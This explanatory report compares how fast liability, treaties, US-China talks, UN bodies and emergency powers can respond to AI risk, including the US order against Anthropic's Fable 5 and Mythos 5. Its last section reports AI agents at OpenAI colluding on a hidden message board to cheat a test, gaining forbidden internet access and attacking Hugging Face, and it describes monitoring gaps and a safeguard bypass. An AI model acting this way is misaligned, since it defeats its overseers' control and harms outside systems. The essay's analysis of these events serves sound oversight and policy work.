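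Liability gives developers the least incentive to prevent the largest harms, because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, its developer could pay at most $100 billion, and victims would win half the time. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the developer's expected liability is only $500 million. A developer that considered only its liability would refuse to spend $1 billion to remove the risk entirely, even though doing so would prevent $10 billion in expected harm.

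The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed narrowing this gap by having courts add punitive damages when an AI system causes a harm that could easily have been much worse. The damages would reflect the catastrophe that the developer had risked. Developers would pay for some of the danger while they still had the money, and would have a reason to reduce it before any harm occurred. But judges would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that didn't happen, and defendants with billions of dollars at stake would probably appeal.

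## How long do treaties take?

Courts and legislatures can bind a developer only where they have jurisdiction, so a US limit on dangerous models would leave Chinese developers free to build them. A treaty could bind both countries, but only if both agreed to it. The first binding treaty on AI has been in preparation for more than seven years and is still not in force. Governments have twice finished a treaty on nuclear dangers within months, though under unusual conditions.

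### The stages of a treaty

Governments first have to put a problem on their agenda and be willing to negotiate over it. Negotiators then agree on a text and states sign it, which signals support but usually doesn't bind them to its main duties. States become bound when they ratify the treaty, generally after a vote in their legislatures, and it enters into force once enough of them have ratified. If the treaty limits something a state could do in secret, the others also need a way to verify that it complies.

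| | Council of Europe AI convention | Chemical Weapons Convention | Partial Test Ban Treaty | Nuclear accident notification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the agenda | September 2019 | 1968 | 1954 | April 1986 |
| Text finished | March 2024 | September 1992 | 25 July 1963 | 15 August 1986 |
| First signatures | 5 September 2024 | 13 January 1993 | 5 August 1963 | 26 September 1986 |
| In force | Not by 4 December 2026 | 29 April 1997 | 10 October 1963 | 27 October 1986 |
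| Signature to entry into force | 820 days so far | 1,567 days | 66 days | 31 days |
| Verification | States report on themselves | International inspectors | Each state's own sensors | None |

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. It set up its first AI committee in September 2019. When the committee met that November, OpenAI had just released the full version of GPT-2, an early language model whose text often drifted off topic within a page. The committee studied whether a treaty was needed, and a second committee negotiated the text from 2022. TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence* reports that the EU and 11 non-member states, including the United States, took part alongside the 46 members. Ministers adopted the treaty on 17 May 2024, 56 months after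 the first committee was set up.

Ratification has been slow even though the convention has many supporters. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories on 23 October 2026, but only the EU had ratified, on 15 May. It did so 617 days after signing, even though the European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The convention enters into force three to four months after five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. If the other four all came in December 2026, it would enter into force on 1 April 2027.

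The convention requires states to ensure that public authorities, and companies acting for them, use AI consistently with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also provide remedies for people whose rights an AI system violates, and must assess and reduce risks. For other companies, each state can choose between applying the convention's principles directly and taking "other appropriate measures". Norway chose the first and Ukraine the second. The EU declared that it would meet its obligations for private companies through the AI Act, so the treaty will probably change little for developers there.

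The exemptions matter more for frontier models. The convention does not cover national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. The convention also exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company could therefore train a dangerous model and keep it in-house, and the convention would largely not apply, much as with China's generative AI measures. States will report on their own compliance to a conference of the parties, which cannot fine anyone.

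### Chemical weapons, nuclear tests and Chernobyl

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans a whole class of weapons and required states to destroy the ones they had. Diplomats in Geneva took 24 years to write it. Inspection was among the hardest issues, because many of the same chemicals and factories serve civilian industry, and the Soviet Union resisted intrusive inspections until 1987. Negotiators also had to find a way for foreign inspectors to enter a chemical plant without learning its trade secrets. After signature, the treaty took another four years to enter into force, because it needed 65 ratifications and then a further 180 days. Meanwhile, a preparatory commission set up the inspectorate and trained its staff.

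The Partial Test Ban Treaty seems quick only if the count starts late in the process. In March 1954, an American hydrogen bomb test spread fallout over inhabited Pacific islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and calls for a test ban soon followed. Formal talks began in 1958 but stalled over underground explosions, which instruments of the time could not always distinguish from earthquakes. By early 1963, the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year, while the Soviet Union would accept two or three.

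The Americans, Soviets and British then left underground tests out of the treaty. Each side could already detect explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water without entering the other's territory, so they no longer needed inspectors. The final talks opened in Moscow on 15 July 1963 and took ten days. The treaty took effect 87 days after the talks opened. Fallout dropped sharply, but the United States carried out more nuclear tests after the treaty, all underground, than it had before. France and China did not join and kept testing in the atmosphere for years.

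The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident entered into force six months after the Chernobyl accident. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government said nothing publicly until 28 April, after a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. Experts at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) negotiated the convention in four weeks that summer, and states adopted it five months after the accident. It requires a state to promptly notify others, directly or through the IAEA, of an accident that could spread significant radiation across a border.

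Negotiators of both fast treaties had a draft to start from. The United States and Britain had proposed a partial test ban in August 1962, and the IAEA had published guidelines on reporting nuclear accidents in 1985. Each treaty needed the consent of only three governments to take effect, which meant the three nuclear powers in 1963 and any three states in 1986. The duties were also modest, since no country had to give up a weapon or close a reactor. The parties could either verify compliance with existing tools or do without verification.

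Binding duties on reactor safety took much longer, though they would have done more to prevent another Chernobyl. The Convention on Nuclear Safety entered into force in October 1996, ten and a half years after the accident. It relies on countries reviewing one another's reports.

Because people remember these two treaties partly for their speed, we can't use them to estimate how often a crisis produces a treaty within months. But they suggest that the extent of a treaty's obligations affects how long it takes at least as much as the size of the crisis does.

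### The US-China dialogue

Most of the governments that signed the Council of Europe's convention have no companies developing frontier AI. An agreement between the United States and China would cover nearly all the leading companies, so AI has a small number of decisive parties, which helped in 1963.

The United States and China began discussing AI in November 2023, when Presidents Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), a follow-up meeting in Switzerland in 2024 went badly. People who attended said the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. That November, the two sides still agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The talks lapsed under Trump until Claude Mythos Preview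 alarmed both governments.

Trump and Xi agreed to an intergovernmental AI dialogue at their summit in May 2026, and China's foreign ministry confirmed the agreement on 19 May (Brookings, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, 2026). The first round took place in September as part of the two countries' trade consultations, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). During Xi's state visit later that month, after a summer in which AI agents had broken into outside systems, the governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The next round is scheduled for November (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026).

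The United States and China therefore took 34 months after Woodside to agree on a channel, and the agreement did not create a working one. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House gave no start date and that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. In mid-November, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). By contrast, after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Washington and Moscow agreed on a hotline in eight months and had it running ten weeks later.

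An incident channel needs information from companies, unlike a hotline between leaders. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says that both governments would first have to require major developers to report serious incidents at home. They would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other and probably assign technical staff. The United States still has no federal reporting requirement, so its officials might have nothing to pass on. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* similarly suggests that bureaucratic capacity may constrain the dialogue more immediately than mistrust does.

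Governments gain little by hiding the large accidents that the Chernobyl convention covers, because radiation drifts across borders and sets off other countries' instruments. But a model that escapes control inside a company's network may leave no trace that a foreign government can see. Australia, for example, learned of the Medicare intrusion from OpenAI.

The presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. On 20 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation" should begin without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This is a thin statement of principle. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included it. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military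 AI* adds that the two governments had not explained how anyone would monitor compliance or decided which operations count as major.

The next round of the US-China AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Neither government appears to have published an outcome by 4 December. Bessent had said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)). This exchange could improve both countries' rules, but it wouldn't require either country to test models.

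Running the dialogue through trade talks gives it senior officials and regular meetings, but also exposes it to trade disputes. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that the trade truce expires on 10 January 2027 and that in late November Washington announced plans for a 20% tariff on China. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

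The two governments have announced no limits on which models a company may train or release. Trump's position is unclear. He said after Shenzhen that both leaders want regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, but at the APEC summit there he said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation". A formal treaty would also need the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting, a higher threshold than the 60 votes usually needed to advance an ordinary bill. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks September's limited results may already be close to the most the relationship allows.

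### The United Nations

The UN has mostly built institutions for studying and discussing AI. In September 2024, member states promised an international scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI governance. The General Assembly created both 11 months later and appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026. The panel summarises research without recommending particular policies, and the dialogue is an annual meeting of governments and other interested groups. Neither covers military AI. A respected panel could shorten the detection stage by giving governments a shared account of the evidence, but neither body can impose obligations on governments.

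The UN Security Council can impose obligations on all member states faster than a treaty can. Seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, it required all states to criminalise the financing of terrorism and freeze terrorists' assets. States still had to pass and enforce their own laws, which took some of them years. On 23 September 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the Council on AI risks, the Associated Press reported, but the briefing created no legal obligations. Any of the five permanent members, which include the United States and China, could veto a binding resolution on AI, so this route is fast only when those two countries already agree.

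### Why verification could set the minimum time

Even if both governments wanted a binding limit on AI training, each would worry that the other might cheat and gain a lead, so each would want to verify compliance. Inspectors would have to find out where large numbers of AI chips are, what those chips are computing, and whether anyone is hiding a data centre.

Verifying what the chips are computing is difficult because a developer won't hand its model's weights or training methods to a rival state. In a method proposed by Yonadav Shavit in 2023, the developer saves snapshots of the model during training and records the data used. An inspector later picks a short stretch of training between two snapshots, has it rerun, and checks that the result matches the second snapshot. The rerun would have to happen on equipment that both sides trust not to leak the weights to the inspector or let the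 developer fake the result.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes six layers of checks, including security features built into chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and whistleblower programmes. It says these methods are at an early stage, while those for nuclear arms control developed over decades. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that some mechanisms need "serial time", because their steps must happen one after another no matter how much governments spend. Engineers have to build a monitoring device before specialists can try to defeat it, and both countries have to trust the design before anyone installs it on hundreds of thousands of chips.

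Governments can develop these tools while they negotiate, but they can't enforce a verified limit until both are finished. A simple model of the time from the start of talks to an enforced limit is

$$T = \max(N,\; V - H) + I,$$

where $N$ is the time to negotiate and ratify the treaty, $V$ is the time to develop and test verification, $H$ is how long before the talks that work began, and $I$ is the time to install the equipment.

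In a hypothetical example, verification takes 36 months to develop and 12 to install, and engineers start work when treaty talks begin. Even if governments negotiate and ratify the treaty in six months, they can't enforce it until 48 months after talks begin, and faster diplomacy would not help. If engineers had started 30 months before the talks, the wait would be 18 months. If time horizons double every four months, they would double four or five times in 18 months, compared with 12 times in 48.

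$V$ may also grow while governments wait. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, could make verification much harder. It also notes that many current designs assume language models will be trained as they are today. A limit based on chips becomes less useful when developers need fewer chips.

Governments could skip verification, as they did in the Biological Weapons Convention. States signed it in 1972 and it entered into force less than three years later, but the Soviet Union secretly built up the largest biological weapons programme in history while a party to it. Governments could instead follow the example of the 1963 test ban and choose a limit they can already check. Satellites can detect the construction and power supply of a very large data centre, so a cap on new ones might need little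 new technology. The cap would not cover existing chips or smaller linked sites, so developers would have a reason to move their work to those, as the nuclear powers moved their tests underground.

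## How fast can governments act with emergency powers?

Some emergency powers need only one official's signature, unlike a treaty, which several governments must agree to. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used such a power against two of Anthropic's models, three days after their release and about a day after a warning reached the White House. If AI time horizons double every four months, they grow by less than 2% in three days. The order came far faster than legislation or ordinary rulemaking usually does, but officials relied on unpublished evidence and a legal theory that lawyers dispute.

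### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and released Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient to release a model this capable to the public.

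| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since release |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models | 0 |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive warns the White House | 2 |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm | The Commerce Department's letter arrives, and Anthropic disables both models within hours | 3 |
| 26 June | Commerce lets listed US organisations use Mythos 5 again | 17 |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls on both models | 21 |
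| 1 July | Anthropic restores public access to Fable 5 | 22 |
| 14 July | The official in charge of export controls answers questions in Congress | 35 |

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing power, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the White House. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, drawing on Politico, says senior officials spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick joined tense calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Officials called export controls a "last resort". People close to Anthropic disputed that account and described a 90-minute deadline, according to We Got This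 Covered, which also relies on Politico.

The decision was less sudden than these 24 hours suggest. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the administration had first threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks earlier, because a foreign entity with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had obtained access to Mythos. Someone close to Anthropic said the company had ended this access without needing the threat. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites one unnamed person who said concern about this access partly prompted the June order. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) notes that Anthropic says officials never raised this concern. If the concern contributed, R was a few weeks rather than a day. Either way, officials had already chosen export controls as their tool when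 Amazon's warning arrived.

### How an is-informed letter works

BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, can privately send a company an "is-informed" letter to tell it that it now needs a licence to export a named item. BIS doesn't have to publish a draft or take comments first, and the requirement binds the company as soon as the letter arrives. In August 2022, for example, BIS told Nvidia to get a licence before selling its best AI chips to China, and it published a general rule 42 days later.

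Lutnick signed the letter to Anthropic, which Bloomberg published on 16 June. He relied mainly on section 4817 of United States Code's *Title 50*, part of the 2018 export-control law. The section provides for control in two steps:

1. Several agencies together identify emerging technologies that are essential to national security. This process must include a notice-and-comment period.
2. The Commerce Secretary controls exports of the technologies they identify. The Secretary can publish regulations or use interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export".

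The second step allows an "is-informed" letter. Lutnick also cited a regulation on exports for military intelligence. According to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the requirement would last until BIS changed or withdrew it, and violations could bring criminal and civil penalties.

### Why an order about foreigners shut out Americans too

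The order covered foreign nationals anywhere, including those working in the United States. US law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. US citizens and permanent residents don't count as foreign nationals under the rule, so Anthropic could lawfully have kept serving them.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Because the order took effect immediately, the company disabled both models for everyone. Checking users at login would not have been enough for business customers, whose software may send requests to a model automatically. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to work out which employees could reach the models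 through such software.

A few weeks' notice might have let Anthropic build identity checks and keep its American users, but it would also have left the flaw open in the meantime. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026) noted at the time, in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, that the order also cut off Anthropic's own foreign employees, some of whom may have been the researchers needed to fix the flaw. Commerce restored the employees' access to Mythos 5 on 26 June.

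### Was the danger serious enough?

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said the flaw gave users a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety. A senior official said the National Security Agency had verified Amazon's findings. The administration published no analysis that would let outsiders check either claim.

Anthropic objected that the letter contained no details of the security concern and that officials had given it only verbal evidence. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company called the flaw narrow and said that perfect safeguards are probably impossible for any developer at present. It argued that if every flaw of this kind justified a recall, all frontier releases would stop. In later tests, it found that several less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from a Chinese company,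 could identify the same software vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had found, according to Amazon's report.

Anthropic also says that researchers from CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". This would be surprising, since the department had just restricted the model over the old safeguards. But Anthropic had an interest in making the flaw look small, and strong safeguards can still have a serious gap. The public evidence favours Anthropic's account, mainly because the government published little evidence.

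Anthropic did not dispute that the government should be able to stop a dangerous release. Days before the letter, Amodei had called for such a power, with protection against political favouritism. The company wanted Congress to create a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, by the export lawyer Loveless (2026), makes the case that officials who fear a dangerous capability is spreading should "stop the deemed export first and adjudicate the technical merits later". That is reasonable if the adjudication happens, but in this case the two sides settled in private.

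As part of the settlement, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026). It also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before.

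### Was the order lawful?

The main legal problem is that users of Fable 5 never receive the model. They send prompts to Anthropic's servers and get answers back, but the model's weights stay on the servers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules, and that potential access to a technology does not normally count as releasing it. The government could reply that foreign developers can copy some of a model's abilities by training their own model on its answers (distillation). But the rules on deemed exports exclude compiled software, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it, so the possibility of copying may not be enough to make access an export.

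Rozenshtein found the order more plausible. Export rules cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, and that information could include an answer that helps someone build a cyber weapon. That theory supports restricting dangerous answers much better than banning all foreign use. The House of Representatives had also passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover such access.

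Section 4817 raises two more doubts. It lets the Secretary control technology that the interagency process has identified, and no public record shows that the process had identified Fable 5 or Mythos 5. It also forbids controls on anything exempt under section 1702(b), which protects "informational materials" such as books and films. Harvard Law Review treats this exemption as a limit on economic sanctions but not on export controls, though the text of section 4817 appears to apply it to controls under that section too. Legion, which sued over the order (see the section on courts), has argued that the models qualify for the exemption.

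The regulation on military intelligence also fits the order poorly, because it concerns users from certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, while the order covered every foreign national. Chris McGuire, a former official, said on ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that the administration was meanwhile not enforcing the Biden-era controls on exporting models.

### What Congress learned

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, presented the bureau's budget request to the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 14 July (Kessler, 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*), and members asked him about the letter. According to S&P Global (2026), he testified that it had not gone through an interagency review and that none was required. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications but do not have to approve is-informed letters, which partly explains how BIS could issue this one so quickly.

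Kessler denied that the decision rested on a phone call and said it followed an evaluation of the risks. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to CAISI. BIS was asking for $301 million to enforce controls, up from $122 million, while CAISI, whose work helps determine which models need controls, had about $10 million a year.

Democrats complained that officials were making policy through private letters instead of public rules. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler replied that more regulation did not mean more national security. However, *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026) reports that Kessler also described the restrictions as a step towards government-wide standards for reviewing models.

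Asked about companies that might ignore the voluntary testing framework under Executive Order 14409, Kessler said they now know that BIS has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". OpenAI had accepted a temporary limit on the launch of GPT-5.6 in June, but NDTV Profit (2026) quotes the company's warning that such oversight "should not become the long-term default".

### Other US powers

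| Power | Trigger | Speed in past use | Reach | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is-informed letter | Commerce sees a national security risk in an export | About a day from the final warning | One company's exports | Does not cover American users or a company's own development work |
| Defense Production Act | The president sees a need for national defence | 90 days to the first AI reports | US companies' production and information | Poorly suited to stopping a release |
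| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | The president declares an emergency over a foreign threat | Same day for some sanctions, 17 months for rules on AI investment | Transactions and property with a foreign interest | Exempts informational materials |
| Procurement exclusion | An official finds a supply-chain risk | About a week from threat to designation | Government agencies and their contractors | Everyone else can keep using the product |

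Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. It lets the president put government orders ahead of a company's other business and collect information about industry. President Biden used the power to collect information in an executive order of 30 October 2023. The order required developers training a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations to report their training plans, their protections for the weights and their safety test results. The first reports were due within 90 days, which is fast for a new reporting duty.

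BIS proposed a rule in September 2024 to make the reports quarterly, but had not finished it when Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. The order had lasted 448 days. In February 2026, the Pentagon threatened to use the same Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without its restrictions on military use. Governments can use emergency powers to remove safeguards as well as impose them. Most of the Act's powers also lapse unless Congress renews them.

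The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president block transactions after declaring an emergency over an unusual threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad. Trump used it in 2025 to impose tariffs on most of the world. On 20 February 2026, more than a year after the first tariff order, the Supreme Court ruled that the Act does not authorise tariffs. By then, importers had paid well over $100 billion in these tariffs.

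The ruling left the power to block transactions in place, so a president could still try to stop a foreign company from buying access to a model. But the ruling makes it riskier to read new powers into the Act's general wording, and the exemption for informational materials might protect a model's answers. The Act would also be hard to use if an American company lost control of its own system, because the threat must have a foreign source.

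Declaring an emergency does not guarantee a quick result. Biden declared one in August 2023 over investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum technology, but the Treasury's rules did not take effect until January 2025. The Treasury had to define which investments the rules covered, and that took as long as ordinary rulemaking sometimes does.

Procurement exclusion is quick because the government is only deciding what it and its contractors will buy. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March 2026, about a week after threatening to do so. The designation hurt the company, but Claude remained available to the public, so this power does little to contain a dangerous model.

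### Italy, the European Commission and the United Kingdom

Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, stopped ChatGPT more than three years before the Fable 5 order. On 20 March 2023, a fault at OpenAI exposed some users' chat titles and payment details. Ten days later, the authority's president signed an urgent order barring OpenAI from processing Italian users' data. The order cited the fault, the lack of a legal basis for collecting personal data to train the model, inaccurate information about people and the lack of age checks. OpenAI responded by blocking users in Italy.

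The Garante published its conditions for lifting the order in April, and OpenAI restored the service on 28 April, 29 days after the order. By then OpenAI had given users more information, a way to object to the use of their data for training, and an age check. These measures addressed privacy complaints, not fears about dangerous capabilities. The Garante could act quickly because data-protection law already applied to almost every chatbot, but that law gives a regulator no clear power to act against a model solely because it is good at hacking.

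The Garante acted even faster against the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025. Two days after asking the company for information, it ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. DeepSeek had claimed that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. Its app disappeared from Italian app stores, but anyone could still download the weights of its main model and run the model on their own computers.

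Since 2 August 2026, Article 93 of the EU's AI Act has allowed the Commission to ask the provider of a general-purpose AI model to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can first hold talks with the provider and make any commitments the provider offers binding. A provider that refuses a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

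The provider normally gets at least ten working days to respond before the Commission acts, though it can skip this step in urgent cases. Officials may want to evaluate the model first, which could take another week or two. A careful first use of this power might therefore take about a month. The Commission does not appear to have ordered a recall by early December 2026, so this estimate is untested. An order would cover only the EU market, so the provider could keep selling the model elsewhere.

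The UK's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 has the widest formal reach. Ministers can make emergency regulations with almost the force of an Act of Parliament if an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security. The emergency must have happened, be happening or be about to happen, and existing law must be too slow or too weak to deal with it. The regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case, but ministers can make new ones.

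The British government did not use these powers even during the COVID-19 pandemic, when it relied on public health law and a new Act instead. A model helping attackers shut down hospitals would probably meet the test, but a laboratory result suggesting that next year's model could do so probably would not, because the emergency would not yet be imminent. Most frontier developers run their models from abroad, so British ministers could more easily cut off local access than shut a model down.

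### What speed bought and what it cost

The 18 days of controls on Fable 5 removed any danger from the flaw while Anthropic and the government studied it. Anthropic could have trained the new classifier with the model still online, so the shutdown's benefit depends on how likely misuse was during those days. Nobody has published evidence of a harmful attack that used the flaw. Officials may have known more, but without a public account, outsiders can't tell whether the shutdown prevented any harm.

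The harms are easier to see. Anthropic's customers lost the model for about a fifth of the 84 days before its successor came out, and defenders lost a tool for finding vulnerabilities in their own systems. In an open letter covered in iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*, dozens of security experts called the order a unilateral disarmament of Western defenders. The order also showed foreign buyers that Washington could switch off a model without warning. According to Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026), the order conflicted with the administration's own programme for selling American AI to allies.

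Much of the secrecy was avoidable. The Garante published its reasons and conditions and still acted within ten days. The US government would have had good reason to hide the technical details of the flaw, but it could have published how serious it judged the flaw to be, who assessed it and what Anthropic had to do to regain access.

Lutnick needed only another letter to lift the order, but nothing required anyone to reconsider it. Britain's emergency regulations expire after 30 days, whereas the letter to Anthropic could have stayed in force for years. Lifting the order restored access but did not make up for lost sales or work.

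Without a published standard, political misuse is hard to rule out. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber abilities. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company. Fortune (2026) reports that Sacks denied any connection to the Pentagon dispute. Amazon's warning gave officials a real security reason to investigate the model, and they lifted the controls within three weeks, which is some evidence that they did not plan to punish the company. But an official who wanted to punish a developer could send the same letter, and the developer would have to comply before any court heard the case.

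Companies may also become more reluctant to report problems. The day after Amazon reported a flaw in a partner's product, the product became unavailable. A developer that finds a similar flaw in its own model might now wait until it has a fix before telling the government, which would lengthen the detection stage.

Even a lawful and well-founded order works only on a model that someone can still switch off. Anthropic could disable Fable 5 because it ran the model on servers that it or its cloud partners controlled. If thieves had copied the weights, or Anthropic had published them, the letter would have had no effect on those copies. The letter also did not affect Kimi K2.7, which remained available throughout the 18 days.

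## What did institutions do after the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face?

AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models, 29 days after the Commerce Department's letter shut off Fable 5. An export order would have done little this time, because the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release. By 4 December, 144 days after the attack ended, governments had opened several inquiries and companies had made voluntary commitments, but no new federal law or rule required AI developers to do anything differently.

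### The attack and the August reports

OpenAI was testing how well several models could carry out cyberattacks, with many of its usual safeguards switched off. It meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents instead used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat on the test. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, which ran from 11 to 13 July. The most common motive in their recorded reasoning was to learn how the test's scoring worked so that they could trick it, but the attack did not improve their scores.

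Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder reached some internal datasets and credentials but that the company found no tampering with public models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and rebuilt the affected systems, so the attack fits the definition of a warning shot. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) uses the same term. One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

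Signs had appeared earlier inside OpenAI. Agents in a training run left their first unauthorised message on 12 May, and later that month an internal team noticed such messages and the agents' forbidden internet access. On 5 July, OpenAI opened a security incident after agents caused an outage. Staff rebuilt the affected service, which incidentally erased the agents' message board. The leaders handling the outage did not know about the board, and testing resumed. By 8 July, the agents had set up a new board.

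OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it had by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI had improved its monitors using lessons from the attack. In July, it was not running such monitoring on these tests.

OpenAI began investigating only after an alert on 19 July. According to Willison (2026), *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the company discovered its role when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, 70 days after the first message and about eight weeks after its own staff had noticed the behaviour. Most of that time was a head start ($t_1 - t_0$ in the earlier notation) that only OpenAI could have used.

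Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis on 26 August, six weeks after the attack, alongside OpenAI's own 37-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts but limited their work to the agents' behaviour, mainly between 7 and 13 July. They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or planned remedies. METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

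### A timeline of the response

An inquiry gathers information. A voluntary commitment is a promise that a company can drop without legal penalty. A binding duty must be followed, and enforcement is when an authority issues an order or punishes someone under such a duty. Some events fit none of these types.

| Date | Days since 13 July | Event | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 July 2026 | 3 | Hugging Face discloses the attack | Inquiry, by the company |
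| 20 July | 7 | OpenAI links its own agents to the attack | Inquiry, by the company |
| 23 July | 10 | House members introduce the AI Kill Switch Act | Proposed binding duty |
| 2 August | 20 | European Commission can enforce the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models | Binding duty from a 2024 law |
| 7 August | 25 | OpenAI slows work on its Astra model | Voluntary commitment |
| 18 August | 36 | OpenAI announces a two-week training pause | Voluntary commitment |
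| Late August | 42–47 | EU sends requests for information | Inquiry |
| 31 August | 49 | Anthropic describes its own pauses | Voluntary commitment |
| 5–11 September | 54–60 | Senator Josh Hawley opens a probe of OpenAI | Inquiry |
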